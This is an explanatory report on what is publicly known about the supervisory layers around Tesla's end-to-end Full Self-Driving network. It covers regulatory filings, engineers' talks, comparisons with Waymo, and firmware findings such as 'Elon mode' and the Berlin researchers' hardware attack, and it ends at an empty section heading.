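# What is publicly known about the supervisory layers in Tesla's end-to-end Full Self-Driving

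## Tesla's driving products, the idea of a supervisory layer, and the kinds of evidence

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), is a driver-assistance system that the American carmaker Tesla sells to owners of its electric cars. It steers, accelerates and brakes on highways and city streets, and it handles turns, traffic lights and lane changes along a navigation route. The driver watches the road and stays responsible. Tesla has said that since version 12, released in 2024, a single neural network trained on driving video does the work that hand-written rules used to do. Engineers call this design end-to-end because one network covers everything from camera images to steering and acceleration.

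Emergency braking, speed settings, a cabin camera aimed at the driver and, in Tesla's taxis, company staff can all restrain that network. A supervisory layer is any software or person outside the driving network that can limit, override or stop what the network does. Tesla has disclosed only parts of this arrangement, and outsiders have pieced together the rest from official documents, engineers' talks, the cars' software and how the cars drive.

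### Two products and five versions

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, in its J3016 standard. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both while a human supervises at all times. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some conditions, but a human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human fallback within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours its makers designed it for. A Level 5 system has no such limits.

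FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 product. *Article 39*, a safety case that Tesla published for European regulators, quotes the SAE standard, under which a level "expresses the design intention for the feature". A car can therefore complete a whole trip without help and still be at Level 2 if its maker leaves the driver to notice and correct errors. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) calls such products "L2++", a label that is common in the industry but is not an SAE level.

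The robotaxi service is Tesla's attempt at Level 4, and its passengers have no duty to supervise. It opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a small fleet and a safety employee in the passenger seat, and remote staff could watch the cars and potentially intervene, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. The fleet now includes the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, as well as the Model Y, an ordinary production car. In autumn 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was considering an inquiry into speeding in school zones that could cover about 1,000 vehicles of both models, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*.

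Tesla's supervised and driverless products share much of their software. According to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, told investors that the Cybercab and the Model Y robotaxis run the same software and that customers would soon receive it in version 15. Customer cars would still have to join Tesla's geofences (map boundaries that confine the cars to a set area) and its fleet management before they could run without a driver. If that account is right, much of the difference between the two products lies outside the neural network.

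Version 11 was the last generation before the switch to end-to-end driving. Version 12 followed in 2024, and that spring Tesla changed the product's name from "Full Self-Driving Beta" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Stumpf (2024), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving Comes Out Of Beta, But Must Be Supervised*, noted that Tesla announced the change only in its release notes, which also warned drivers that the software "does not make your vehicle autonomous". Version 13 arrived in late 2024 and version 14 in October 2025.

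Version 15 began reaching American customers on 21 November 2026. The Malaysian motoring site paultan.org reported in *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) that trackers had so far found it only on Model Ys with Tesla's newer AI4 computer, and that chief executive Elon Musk had promised a wide release in December. Cars with the older HW3 computer run a reduced "v14.3 Lite". Version 15 still requires the driver to watch the road at all times.

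According to The Indian Express' *Tesla renames ‘Full Self-Driving’ to ‘Assisted Driving’ in Europe*, Tesla changed the name again on its European websites in October 2026, to "Tesla Assisted Driving", after regulators objected that the old name misled buyers. The American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

### A driving function, a checker and a fallback

The simplest supervisory layer has three parts. A driving function proposes an action, a checker compares the proposal with a rule, and a fallback action replaces the proposal if it breaks the rule. For example, if the network's output would take the car to 60 mph where the checker's limit is 55, the checker rejects the command and the fallback sends 55 to the motor instead. Safety engineers call this a doer/checker design. It is attractive because the checker can be small and simple enough to test thoroughly, which nobody can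 do with a large neural network.

A checker can still fail when its own information is wrong, though. If the speed limit it enforces comes from a sign and the camera misreads that sign, the checker will enforce the wrong limit.

A ceiling of this kind is a hard limit, meaning a fixed bound written by engineers that holds whatever the network outputs. A conditioning input is a signal fed into the network, such as a driving style the driver has picked, and the network has learned to behave differently when that signal changes. A "calm" setting may make the car slower on nearly every road, but it doesn't guarantee a lower speed on any particular road.

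A layer can sit in four places relative to the network.

| Place | How it acts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before the network | Controls whether the network may drive, and what information it receives | A lockout after repeated inattention; the robotaxi map boundary; a driving style chosen by the driver |
| After the network | Compares the network's output with a bound and changes it if necessary | A cap on speed or on sideways acceleration |
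| Beside the network | Assesses the road separately and can apply the brakes | Automatic emergency braking |
| Above the network | A person watches and takes over | The driver, a safety monitor in a robotaxi, a remote operator |

Driver monitoring belongs in two of these places, because it checks the human who supervises the network and can also stop the network from driving. In its European filing, Tesla describes warnings that escalate to a demand to take over immediately, and then to a controlled stop if the driver does not respond. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, adds that a persistently inattentive driver temporarily loses the ability to switch the system on.

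A layer placed after the network is the hardest for outsiders to detect. The car moves the same way whether the network proposed a modest speed or software capped a higher one.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Statements deserve more weight when they bear directly on the mechanism in question and when their source would face consequences if they were false. Regulators' findings, sworn testimony and formal filings therefore rank highest. A company that misleads a regulator risks penalties or the loss of an approval, and the regulator can test the car itself. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and a review of how Tesla had collected and analysed its own data.

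This is good evidence of how the car behaved in those tests, but it reveals little about how the software is built, because RDW keeps manufacturers' commercially sensitive information confidential. RDW first wrote that strict driver monitoring made Tesla's system safer than other driver-assistance systems, but in the later explanation it changed this to "at least as safe as". It reported about 24 million kilometres driven in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents" and did not define "relevant". It also warns that the American and European versions are not comparable, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. Tesla's own filings carry legal risk for the company, but Tesla, as the applicant, still chose which facts to include.

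Technical talks can establish what Tesla meant to build at the time, since engineers explaining a design to other engineers usually get the outline right. One such talk is a conference presentation by Elluswamy, to which Tesla refers European regulators for an account of the end-to-end approach. But a speaker's omission doesn't prove that the car lacks a feature. A talk about the network might never mention a speed cap even if the car has one.

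Release notes and owner's manuals are good evidence of which settings exist and what Tesla tells drivers about them, but weak evidence of performance. For version 15, Tesla advertised "25x better handling of safety critical cases", while the release notes put the 25-fold gain in the "critical intervention rate", and Phil Duan, who helps lead Tesla's self-driving work, wrote that the new version is "25x safer" than version 14 across the fleet. These are three different claims, and Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or the baseline.

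Executives' remarks rank lower still, since many of them are forecasts or simplifications. In April 2026 Musk told investors that customers would "probably" get unsupervised driving in the fourth quarter. By October Elluswamy expected the first customer cars to join the robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027. However, remarks on an earnings call carry some legal risk, and an engineering executive's plain description of what the software contains is better evidence than a promised date.

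Firmware analysis means extracting the software from a car's computer and reading its file names, settings and text. It is independent of Tesla and gives outsiders their closest look at the mechanism, so a solid finding can overturn an executive's remark. It still ranks low because a name in a file is weak evidence of a working function. The code may be switched off, left over from an older version, or reserved for test cars.

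Observed behavior shows what the car did, but by itself it almost never shows why. A car that keeps to a limit may have learned to do so from careful drivers, may be responding to a conditioning input, or may have hit a cap in code. Long observation narrows the possible explanations, particularly in traffic that would lead a learned driving model to exceed the limit, but no finite number of trips can prove that the limit always holds. A single clear breach is more informative because it rules out a working hard limit at that value.

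Even when the car breaks a rule, the cause can be unclear. In July 2026 the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tested the system in Brussels zones with a limit of 30 km/h. SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches, with an average speed of 44 km/h, and often displayed the wrong limit. At that time a driver could let the system go up to 50% over the limit, or 45 km/h in these zones. The driver's setting, a misread sign or a learned habit of keeping pace with traffic could each explain the 44 km/h average.

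### The Article 39 filing

Tesla's most detailed public statement to a regulator exists because the European Union requires an authority to approve a type of vehicle or system in advance, whereas in the United States a carmaker certifies its own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards. FSD (Supervised) conflicts in several places with UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems that control both steering and speed. However, Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation lets a national authority provisionally approve new technology that existing rules do not accommodate. Ford used the same route for BlueCruise, its hands-free motorway system.

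Tesla gives three reasons for the conflict. The network's driving path comes from "continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla considers incompatible with deterministic rules; the regulation restricts what the system may do with the controls; and it restricts the conditions in which the system may operate. Tesla asks for five exemptions:

1. On highways, the system may start maneuvers itself and need not ask the driver to put hands on the wheel, provided it can monitor the driver visually.
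2. The same permission applies on other roads.
3. The system may start a maneuver whatever state it detects the driver to be in, and even while it is warning the driver about inattention.
4. The system may corner with more sideways acceleration than the regulation allows.
5. In certain cases the system may drive faster than the speed limit it has detected, to suit surrounding traffic.

Each request would loosen a restriction that Regulation 171 would otherwise place on the car's behavior. To justify this, Tesla cites driver monitoring, "context-aware system limits", driver education and on-screen warnings in addition to the network, and writes that safety "is not contingent on flawless performance". Tesla thus formally acknowledges that safety depends partly on supervisory layers.

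In the filing, Tesla reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD (Supervised) than in its cars driven manually with active safety features, depending on the type of road. These figures measure the whole system, including the attentive driver and the emergency brake, and the comparison does not separate their contributions from the network's. Tesla also concedes that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it tells readers to treat the results as observational associations. If a driver switches the system off in heavy rain, for example, those harder miles count as manual driving. A study on fixed routes in six European cities partly addresses this weakness. It included more than 230,000 scenario tests and, by Tesla's count, no safety-critical events.

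### Where European approval stands

RDW granted the provisional approval on 10 April 2026, at first for the Netherlands only. Eleven more EU states have since recognised it: Belgium, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Dutch drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but Italy, which recognised the approval on 19 November, requires drivers to keep their hands on it.

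Tesla has changed the system since the approval. On 3 November RDW accepted the new name and a change to the speed margin that drivers can set, which was cut from 50% over the limit to 10% and resets to zero at every start. Later that month Tesla made the attention warnings come sooner and required drivers to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h.

The member states will next vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles on whether to approve the system for the whole EU. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) reports that the agenda for 15 December 2026 lists the file "with possible vote", so the states may still postpone it. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The twelve states that already allow the system hold 28.6% of the population, and they are not obliged to vote yes. Germany supports approval. Adding Germany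 and France to the twelve would bring the total to 14 states and 62.4%, still short of both thresholds.

Reports of the French position conflict. Tesla Mag wrote in late November that the government had not made its view public, but TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* says France is refusing to authorise the system as it stands. Sweden's transport administration wants the ability to exceed speed limits removed altogether. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety-related changes before any EU-wide approval.

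The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, opposes approval, partly because neither RDW's test criteria nor its results are public. It knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has rejected. If the committee rejected this one, RDW would have to withdraw its approval within six months, which would also end the national recognitions. Approving it would have effects beyond Tesla, because the Commission would then have to bring Regulation 171 into line with the system it had exempted.

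## What Tesla says neural networks replaced

Before version 12, neural networks in Tesla's cars interpreted the camera images, and hand-written code made many of the driving decisions. The networks located lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights and predicted where moving objects would go. One of them, the occupancy network, estimated the probability that each point in the space around the car was occupied. A planner then used this three-dimensional model to choose the car's path and speed.

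### The planner before version 12

Tesla's engineers explained the planner in autumn 2022 at AI Day, a public presentation of the company's AI work. Their example was a car coming out of a side street while a pedestrian crosses ahead and another vehicle approaches from the right. The Tesla's best path depends on what the others do, and what they do depends on the Tesla. Solving this joint problem took about 10 milliseconds, the planner had to decide every 50 milliseconds, and a crowded intersection could hold more than 20 road users with several possible moves each. The planner therefore searched selectively:

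1. It picked possible goals from the lanes ahead or, where no lanes existed, from places where human drivers tended to go.
2. It generated candidate paths to those goals, partly with classical optimization and partly with a network trained on customers' driving.
3. It took the most critical interaction first, such as whether to pass in front of the pedestrian or yield, and split the search into branches.
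4. It scored the branches, dropped the poor ones and went on to the next interaction.

According to chshih2's study notes, *Tesla autopilot planning* (2023), the score covered collisions, comfort, the likelihood of a driver intervention and resemblance to human driving. The collision and comfort checks were physical calculations of whether the paths of two road users would conflict, and how much acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) a maneuver would need. Two small networks supplied the other scores. Tesla had trained one on moments when drivers took over from the software and the other on ordinary human driving. CleanTechnica, in *Similarities Between Tesla FSD And Cruise, Argo AI, & Waymo*, likened the process to the one used by the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo.

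So Tesla already used neural networks for part of the planning before version 12, but it kept an explicit collision check running in the car. That check was weaker than a hard limit. In the AI Day example, a high penalty made the search unlikely to pursue a path that cut in front of the pedestrian, but the engineers did not describe an absolute veto. The check also depended on the perception networks, so it could not react to a pedestrian they had missed.

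Version 11 extended this design to highways. It replaced highway software that was more than four years old and could handle only simple lane-based maneuvers, according to Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11 Release Notes*, a copy of Tesla's text. By then Tesla was preparing to drop the planner. In his *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote* that June, Elluswamy (2023) said a network could also do all of the motion planning, as "one more task", but gave no details.

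### Version 12 and the 300,000 lines

Musk demonstrated version 12 in August 2023, on a livestream from a Model S in Palo Alto. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) quotes him as saying that version 11 had "over 300,000 lines of C++" and that there was "basically none of that in version 12". Musk said that no line of code made the car slow for speed bumps, leave room for cyclists or stop at stop signs, and that it had learned all of this from video.

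A network that copies people will roll through stop signs, because only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop at them, according to Elluswamy. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. The old design would have met the legal requirement with an instruction in code. During the livestream, the car slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Later it nearly ran a red light, and Musk intervened. This was a test version, months before any customer had it, but its mistakes illustrate the difference between a trained tendency and a hard limit.

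The company made a narrower claim in the release notes for version 12, which Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024) quotes. Tesla wrote that the version "upgrades the city-streets driving stack to a single end-to-end neural network", replacing "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". A driving stack is the set of programs that together drive the car.

Musk spoke of version 12 as a whole, but the release notes cover only city streets. "Basically none" cannot be true of all the software in the car, because ordinary code still has to read the cameras, run the network and pass messages to the motor and brakes. Musk probably meant the code that made driving decisions, since all his examples were driving decisions and he contrasted version 12 with the "explicit control stack" of version 11. The release notes are better evidence, but they don't rule out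 other code. Tesla has never published a list of what the 300,000 lines did, and saying that a network replaced them does not establish that every check in the old planner was removed.

### The change on highways

For months after version 12 reached customers, their cars still used hand-written driving code on highways. Fortune (2025) dates the switch to the end of September 2024. Tesla's Cybertruck pickup received the new highway software first, and other models followed in October with version 12.5.6, according to Tesla Oracle's *FSD 12.5.6* (2024). The full release notes, reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *FSD 12.5.6 (2024.32.30) brings End-to-End on Highway for all Tesla cars* (2024), repeat the sentence about city streets and list "End to End on Highway" as a separate item below it.

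The October release went to only a small number of cars. Electrek reported a wider one in November, again only for newer vehicles. Cars with the older HW3 computer got end-to-end highway driving around the turn of the year with version 12.6. A highway trip on version 12 in the summer of 2024 is therefore evidence about the old code, even though the screen showed the same version number as on city streets.

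### From two billion tokens to two

Tesla's fullest public account of the network is *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), a talk given in October 2025 at a workshop of the International Conference on Computer Vision and recommended in the Article 39 filing. Elluswamy listed the inputs as video from seven or eight five-megapixel cameras, depending on the car model, along with the navigation route, the car's speed and other data about its motion. He assumed that the network needs about 30 seconds of history, for example to remember who arrived first at a four-way stop. He put the total input at roughly two billion tokens, a token being a small unit of data that a network handles as one piece.

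The figure of two billion tokens is plausible. Tesla's notes for version 13, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Update 2024.45.32.5 (FSD 12.6.2 & 13.2.5)*, list video at 36 frames a second. Seven cameras at that rate deliver about 38 billion pixels in 30 seconds, so each token would stand for about 19 pixels. But Elluswamy later called the setup an illustration, not the exact configuration. The figure describes the size of the problem, and the network in the car may take in far fewer tokens.

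The output is about two tokens, the next steering command and the next acceleration or braking command. When a network compresses so much input into so little output, it could easily learn the wrong cues, such as braking because tree branches are moving instead of because the car ahead is signalling. Tesla tries to prevent this by selecting its training data. Elluswamy has said that customers' cars could supply about 500 years of driving a day, nearly all of it uneventful. Software triggers pick out rare events, and Tesla also compares what the network predicted with what happened next. Engineers then train the whole network together. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy wrote that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Gradients are the correction signals that adjust a network during training,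 so an error in the steering can change how the network processes an image.

He gave several reasons for dropping the modular design, even though it was easier to debug:

- Engineers cannot easily write down what people want from a driver. Braking too early is slow, braking too late is uncomfortable, and the right moment changes with speed and situation.
- The boundary between perception and planning loses information. A perception module may be unsure whether an object is there, and it is hard to carry that doubt through to the planner.
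- A single network takes a predictable amount of time to compute, while code with many branches can take longer in complicated scenes.

His favorite example is a puddle that covers the car's side of a two-way road. Driving around it means entering the oncoming lane, which a car should normally avoid. Whether it should depends on how far the car can see, whether anyone is coming and how bad the puddle is. He showed a car that drove around the puddle, and argued that nobody could have written a fixed penalty for every such case in advance.

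### Whether the extra outputs act as a check

Engineers can also prompt the network to output the occupied space around the car, other vehicles, traffic lights, signs and road edges, or ask it in plain language why it made a decision. Elluswamy said in the October talk that this helps people interpret the model and "sort of gives some guarantees around the safety of the entire system".

To use these outputs as a supervisory layer, the car would have to compute them while driving, compare them with the proposed steering and braking, and change the command when they conflicted. Elluswamy described no such comparison. Moments later he said that "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions", and that everything else was auxiliary and could help the network predict the right actions.

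He was more explicit the following February, at a machine-learning conference. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) explained that engineers can attach this kind of reasoning to the network in training and detach it when the car drives. They may then use it only for debugging, or leave it implicit in the network. In a second talk with the same title, in June 2026, Elluswamy (2026) returned to guarantees, using the example of a blocked road. If the car tries to drive through, engineers can check the network's reasoning to see whether it recognized the closure, and correct the fault with further training.

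Elluswamy seems to use "guarantee" to mean the confidence engineers gain before they release a version. This is useful because it lets them see whether a good decision had a good reason, but it does not stop a bad command on the road.

In the October talk, Elluswamy also described something closer to a check in the car. He said that the network can "think longer" in difficult situations and produce an action consistent with its reasoning. This reasoning would happen while the car drives, but inside the same network. If the network misses a pedestrian, its description of the scene may omit the pedestrian too, and the action and the explanation would agree but both be wrong.

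Tesla's explicit collision checks may have moved from the car into training. The company built a second network that generates artificial camera video in response to the driving network's actions, and the two run in a loop as a simulator. In February, Elluswamy told an audience member that the driving network is penalized for simulated collisions, and that either a model or "explicit collision checks" can detect them. Such a check makes collisions less likely by shaping what the network learns. Unlike the old planner's check, it does not run in the car, so it cannot detect a collision in a situation that training did not cover.

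In the June talk, Elluswamy did describe one check that runs while the car drives. Each car's computer has two main chips with separate power supplies and sensor connections, and each chip holds a copy of the networks. The copies "sort of cross check each other", he said, and if one chip fails, the other can drive the car safely. This protects against broken hardware but much less against wrong decisions, because two copies of a network trained on the same data will tend to make the same mistake. He did not explain what the car does when the copies disagree. He also said that when both chips are working, Tesla uses them together for "higher levels of intelligence", which suggests that they do not merely duplicate each other's computation.

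### Between the network and the brakes

The talks don't describe what happens between the network's output and the steering, motor and brakes. Code at that point could pass each command along unchanged, clip it (for instance, by reducing a steering angle that is too sharp for the car's speed), or veto it and substitute a safer one. Elluswamy said in February that the car receives a new command 36 times a second, so any such check would have to finish within about 28 milliseconds. That is demanding but feasible, since the 2022 planner searched many candidate paths in 50 milliseconds.

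Tesla's descriptions of the network's output differ. In October 2025, Tesla described it as steering and acceleration. In February 2026, Elluswamy described it as "steering or jerk or something like that". In the Article 39 filing, Tesla refers to a "driving trajectory", which normally means a planned path over the next few seconds. If the network produces a trajectory, something else has to convert it into movements of the steering and brakes.

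The release notes for version 12.6 list a "Redesigned controller for smoother, more accurate tracking", according to Not Tesla App's *Update 2024.45.25.10 (FSD 12.6)*. The same line appears in the notes for version 12.6.2. In control engineering, a controller calculates the commands that keep a machine on a target path, and tracking means following that path. If Tesla used the words in this sense, its HW3 cars still had a separate component between the chosen path and the wheels after the move to end-to-end driving. That component could be code or another network. A controller isn't a safety check by itself, because it will follow a bad path as accurately as a good one, but it is a convenient place to put limits because every command passes through it.

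The Article 39 filing does not explain what its "context-aware system limits" cover. They could bound the network's commands or restrict when a driver may switch the system on. Tesla's December 2025 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, does not settle the question either. Kurek's abstract for the talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, describes control that runs from pixels to actuation and mentions "safety considerations" without specifying them.

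In February, Elluswamy said that Tesla was holding back spoken driving commands partly because nobody should be able to tell the car to crash and have it obey. He said that preventing this would require much more safety work and testing, and he did not mention an existing layer that would refuse such a command. This is slight evidence that Tesla has no such layer, but it was an offhand reply to a question about voice control and doesn't show that none exists. Automatic emergency braking, at least, remains in the car, and the files that independent analysts have extracted from Tesla's software give more direct evidence of what else remains.

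### Tesla's case that safety is learned

Tesla seems to attribute safe driving to the network itself. In its Article 39 filing, the company describes collision avoidance, safe following distances and obedience to traffic rules as "natural emergent properties" of learning from good human drivers.

Elluswamy's best example is a highway recording in which the car ahead spins, hits a barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla begins to brake fairly hard, at roughly 4 meters per second squared, before the other car touches the barrier. At that moment the other car is moving out of the Tesla's path, so a simple collision check that extended its current motion forward would not have predicted a collision. In June he added a case from the driverless robotaxi fleet in which a car swerved around cyclists who had fallen into its path, then returned to its lane. He also said that Tesla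 had no data from China when it first released the software there, which he takes as proof that the network learned to drive in general and did not just memorize places.

Tesla chose which recordings to show, so they prove that the network can react this way but can't be used to estimate how often it fails to. The fixed-route tests in the filing are more useful. Tesla reports that the system passed 99.7% of crosswalk tests, 99.2% of intersection tests and 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests. The last figure implies that it did not pass about 77 roundabout tests, though Tesla counted none of them as safety-critical. Learned behavior can be measured by its success rate, but even a high rate doesn't establish what should happen in the remaining cases.

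Elluswamy's argument against code is strongest for rules that depend on the whole scene. For example, a rule against ever entering the oncoming lane would leave the car stuck behind the puddle. But setting a maximum steering angle for each speed does not require weighing puddles against oncoming traffic, and an engineer could write such a limit and still keep the network.

Collision checks fall in between. In his 2023 keynote, Elluswamy pointed out that smoke and flying paper occupy space although a car can drive through them. A checker that braked for everything in the car's path would brake for smoke, and a sudden stop on a highway is also dangerous. The checker would have to correctly interpret what it detects, and that task pushed Tesla toward neural networks.

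### What "end-to-end" covers

Waymo has reached a different conclusion. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "pure end-to-end systems" could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. He said that even the largest AI models hallucinate, and a car cannot start over when that happens. Waymo's view carries some weight because its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. But it also competes with Tesla, and Axios observed that the standards Waymo wants others to meet favor a company with its head start.

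Waymo, however, has disclosed a check that Tesla has not. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), a machine-learning model in its cars proposes trajectories, and a separate onboard validation layer then verifies them. This is the doer/checker design applied to a large neural network. Waymo does not explain there what the layer tests or what happens when a trajectory fails.

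Tesla's and Waymo's systems may be more alike than the companies' public statements suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* says that Waymo also trains its driving model end-to-end, although that model has three parts. One locates individual objects quickly and precisely, one interprets unusual scenes, and one combines their results to decide how to drive. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo argues that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, in which error signals travel back through the whole system however many parts it has, and not an architecture.

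Separate parts make testing easier because engineers who know which objects are in a scene can check whether the first part found them all. Tesla can also have its network output a list of objects, but the result is harder to interpret. Waymo's object data feed into the driving decision, whereas Tesla's engineers may remove the list output before the car drives, so a correct list does not prove that the steering relied on it.

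Understanding AI also suspects that Tesla and Wayve, a British developer of similar systems, play down the modular parts of their software because investors like the idea of a single network. It has some evidence about Wayve, whose own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" that the company has barely explained. It supports its suspicion about Tesla only with the argument that every developer has to deal with the slowness and errors of large models.

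Nebot and Berrio Perez use a stricter definition, under which a large driving model maps raw sensor input directly to driving actions. Elluswamy's account fits both definitions. Neither excludes a supervisory layer, because the correction signals in training run from the controls back to the cameras, and software that checks the network's commands after they are issued is outside that loop. Tesla could add such a checker, or may already have one, and still accurately call the driving network end-to-end. Only the most literal reading of Musk's "basically none" would rule out a checker. Waymo combines an end-to-end network with a checker in its own cars.

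## What firmware analysts and data recovery have shown

A few outsiders have examined the software in Tesla's cars directly. The best known is an analyst who posts under the pseudonym greentheonly, or "green". Security researchers at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) have also broken into Tesla's driving computers and presented their work at conferences. Most of what these outsiders have published concerns Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, in the years before version 12. Outsiders have published little about the end-to-end versions beyond the number and size of the network files.

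### How outsiders examine the software

An analyst first needs root access, or full administrator control, to Tesla's driving computer. The computer runs only software digitally signed by Tesla and gives owners no way to browse its files. With root access, an analyst can copy the programs, see which ones are running and compare the files in each update with those in the previous one.

The programs are hard to read because Tesla's engineers write them in languages such as C++, and a compiler translates that code into machine instructions. The translation discards the programmers' comments. On the Tesla Motors Club forum, AnxietyRanger and others discussed what stays readable: log messages, file names, web addresses and references to other parts of the software. A log message such as "speed command reduced" would be a strong hint of a cap. But engineers can write a cap as a single comparison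 with a number, without a log message. To find such a cap, an analyst has to reconstruct the program's logic from the machine instructions and follow a command through it, which is slow in a large program.

Configuration flags, the named settings that a program reads to decide what to do, are easier to find, but a flag doesn't prove that Tesla uses the function. For example, Armstrong reports in *Tesla's Hardware 4* that greentheonly found in firmware samples that the Hardware 4 computer supported two camera layouts, the existing one and one with extra surround-view cameras. That didn't prove that Tesla would build cars with the extra cameras.

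Analysts can learn even less about decisions from the network files. A neural network consists of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as "stop at stop signs". An analyst can measure the file and perhaps work out what kind of input the network takes, but to learn what it does, they have to run it on many images and record the results, much as a tester does on the road.

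Tesla has also begun to encrypt the weights. In *Glitching AP4*, a conference talk on Hardware 4, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues explained that the car downloads its weights encrypted and decrypts them only inside protected memory. They listed the key to the weights among the items an attacker could extract, but the chip's deepest keys appeared to be safe. They warned that "the window for 3rd party analysis is closing".

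### "Elon mode"

In 2023, Autopilot regularly prompted drivers to apply a slight turning force to the steering wheel to show that they were ready to take over, a prompt owners called the "nag". On 15 June 2023, greentheonly wrote that he had found a setting that "removes steering wheel nag and changes some other settings". He added that the setting "could be controlled remotely" but was not visible to users. Tesla North's *Federal Regulators Probe Tesla’s ‘Elon Mode’ Amid Safety Concerns* (2023) reproduces the post.

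The nickname "Elon mode" came from greentheonly, not Tesla, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot’s ‘Elon Mode’ draws attention from regulators*. Futurism reported that greentheonly told CNBC the setting has a different name inside the company. The nickname is therefore not evidence that Musk used the setting.

On 26 July 2023, about six weeks after the post, NHTSA's acting chief counsel sent Tesla a special order, a legal demand for information. The agency had been investigating Autopilot since August 2021, including how the system keeps drivers engaged. In the covering letter, Donaldson (2023) stated as fact that Tesla "has introduced an Autopilot configuration" that allowed long periods of driving without a prompt. He was more cautious about who could switch it on. The order cited information suggesting that "it may be possible for vehicle owners" to change the monitoring themselves,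 whereas greentheonly had described a setting that owners could not see. NHTSA worried that more drivers would try to activate it now that the public knew of it.

The order contained ten requests. The main ones asked Tesla:

- when it had introduced the setting, and in which software version;
- how many engineering cars and how many customers' cars had the setting, and on how many it was switched on;
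- what steps turned it on and off;
- how long Autopilot could then run without a prompt, and which warnings remained;
- whether it also changed the display, Autopilot's functions or "vehicle control authority";
- why Tesla had put it in customers' cars, and which owners were eligible;
- whether cars using it had been in crashes or near-misses.

A Tesla officer had to sign the answers under oath. Late or incomplete answers could cost the company $26,315 a day, up to about $131.6 million, and falsified answers could bring criminal penalties. NHTSA posted the letter online on 29 August, according to Bloomberg News' *Tesla Ordered by NHTSA to Address New Issue Over Autopilot*. Futurism learned from a follow-up letter that Tesla had met the 25 August deadline, but noted that the public might never see the answers. The order let Tesla request confidential treatment for commercial information.

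NHTSA's letter is good evidence that the regulator believed the setting existed. It is weaker as independent confirmation, because Donaldson did not say how NHTSA had learned of the setting, and greentheonly had already posted about it publicly.

If greentheonly was right, the prompts were a supervisory layer that Tesla could switch off while the driving software kept running. An analyst who found another layer in the code, such as a speed cap, would therefore still have to check whether it was switched on, which could differ between two cars with the same software.

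### What the Berlin researchers extracted

On 27 December 2023, the Berlin researchers presented their attack on the Autopilot computer at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hacker conference in Germany. They used voltage glitching, in which an attacker briefly lowers a chip's supply voltage so that it makes an error during a security check. According to the talk's abstract, CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), this gave them root access to the computer and let them extract "arbitrary code and user data". They also obtained the computer's unique key, which identifies it to Tesla's servers.

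The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* reported that the three doctoral students behind the attack had spent a few hundred euros on tools and bought a circuit board from a local scrap dealer. Tesla gave version 12 to customers only in 2024, so a scrapped board would have held older software. The work therefore demonstrates a way into the computer but provides no information about end-to-end driving.

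The Berliner also reported that the researchers had confirmed the existence of "Elon mode", and SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'* reported that they had been able to activate it. The abstract mentions neither claim. In their later talk on Hardware 4, Kühnapfel and colleagues listed "Elon mode" among "rumors about hidden features" that had motivated the research. They also thanked greentheonly for supplying hardware and answering questions, so the Berlin work adds some support to his account but is not fully independent of it.

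According to SoS-VO, the researchers also recovered a video with GPS coordinates that a previous owner had deleted. Deleted files can often be recovered because many computers mark the space as free but leave the contents in place until something overwrites them. The researchers argued that by protecting the computer, Tesla keeps third parties from camera recordings and sensor data that could help them investigate crashes.

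Such data could also reveal a supervisory layer. Code shows what the software can do, and a log can show which of those things it did on a particular drive. If the log held both the network's output and the command that reached the brakes, an investigator could compare the two, which camera footage alone does not allow.

### What the files show about versions 12 and 13

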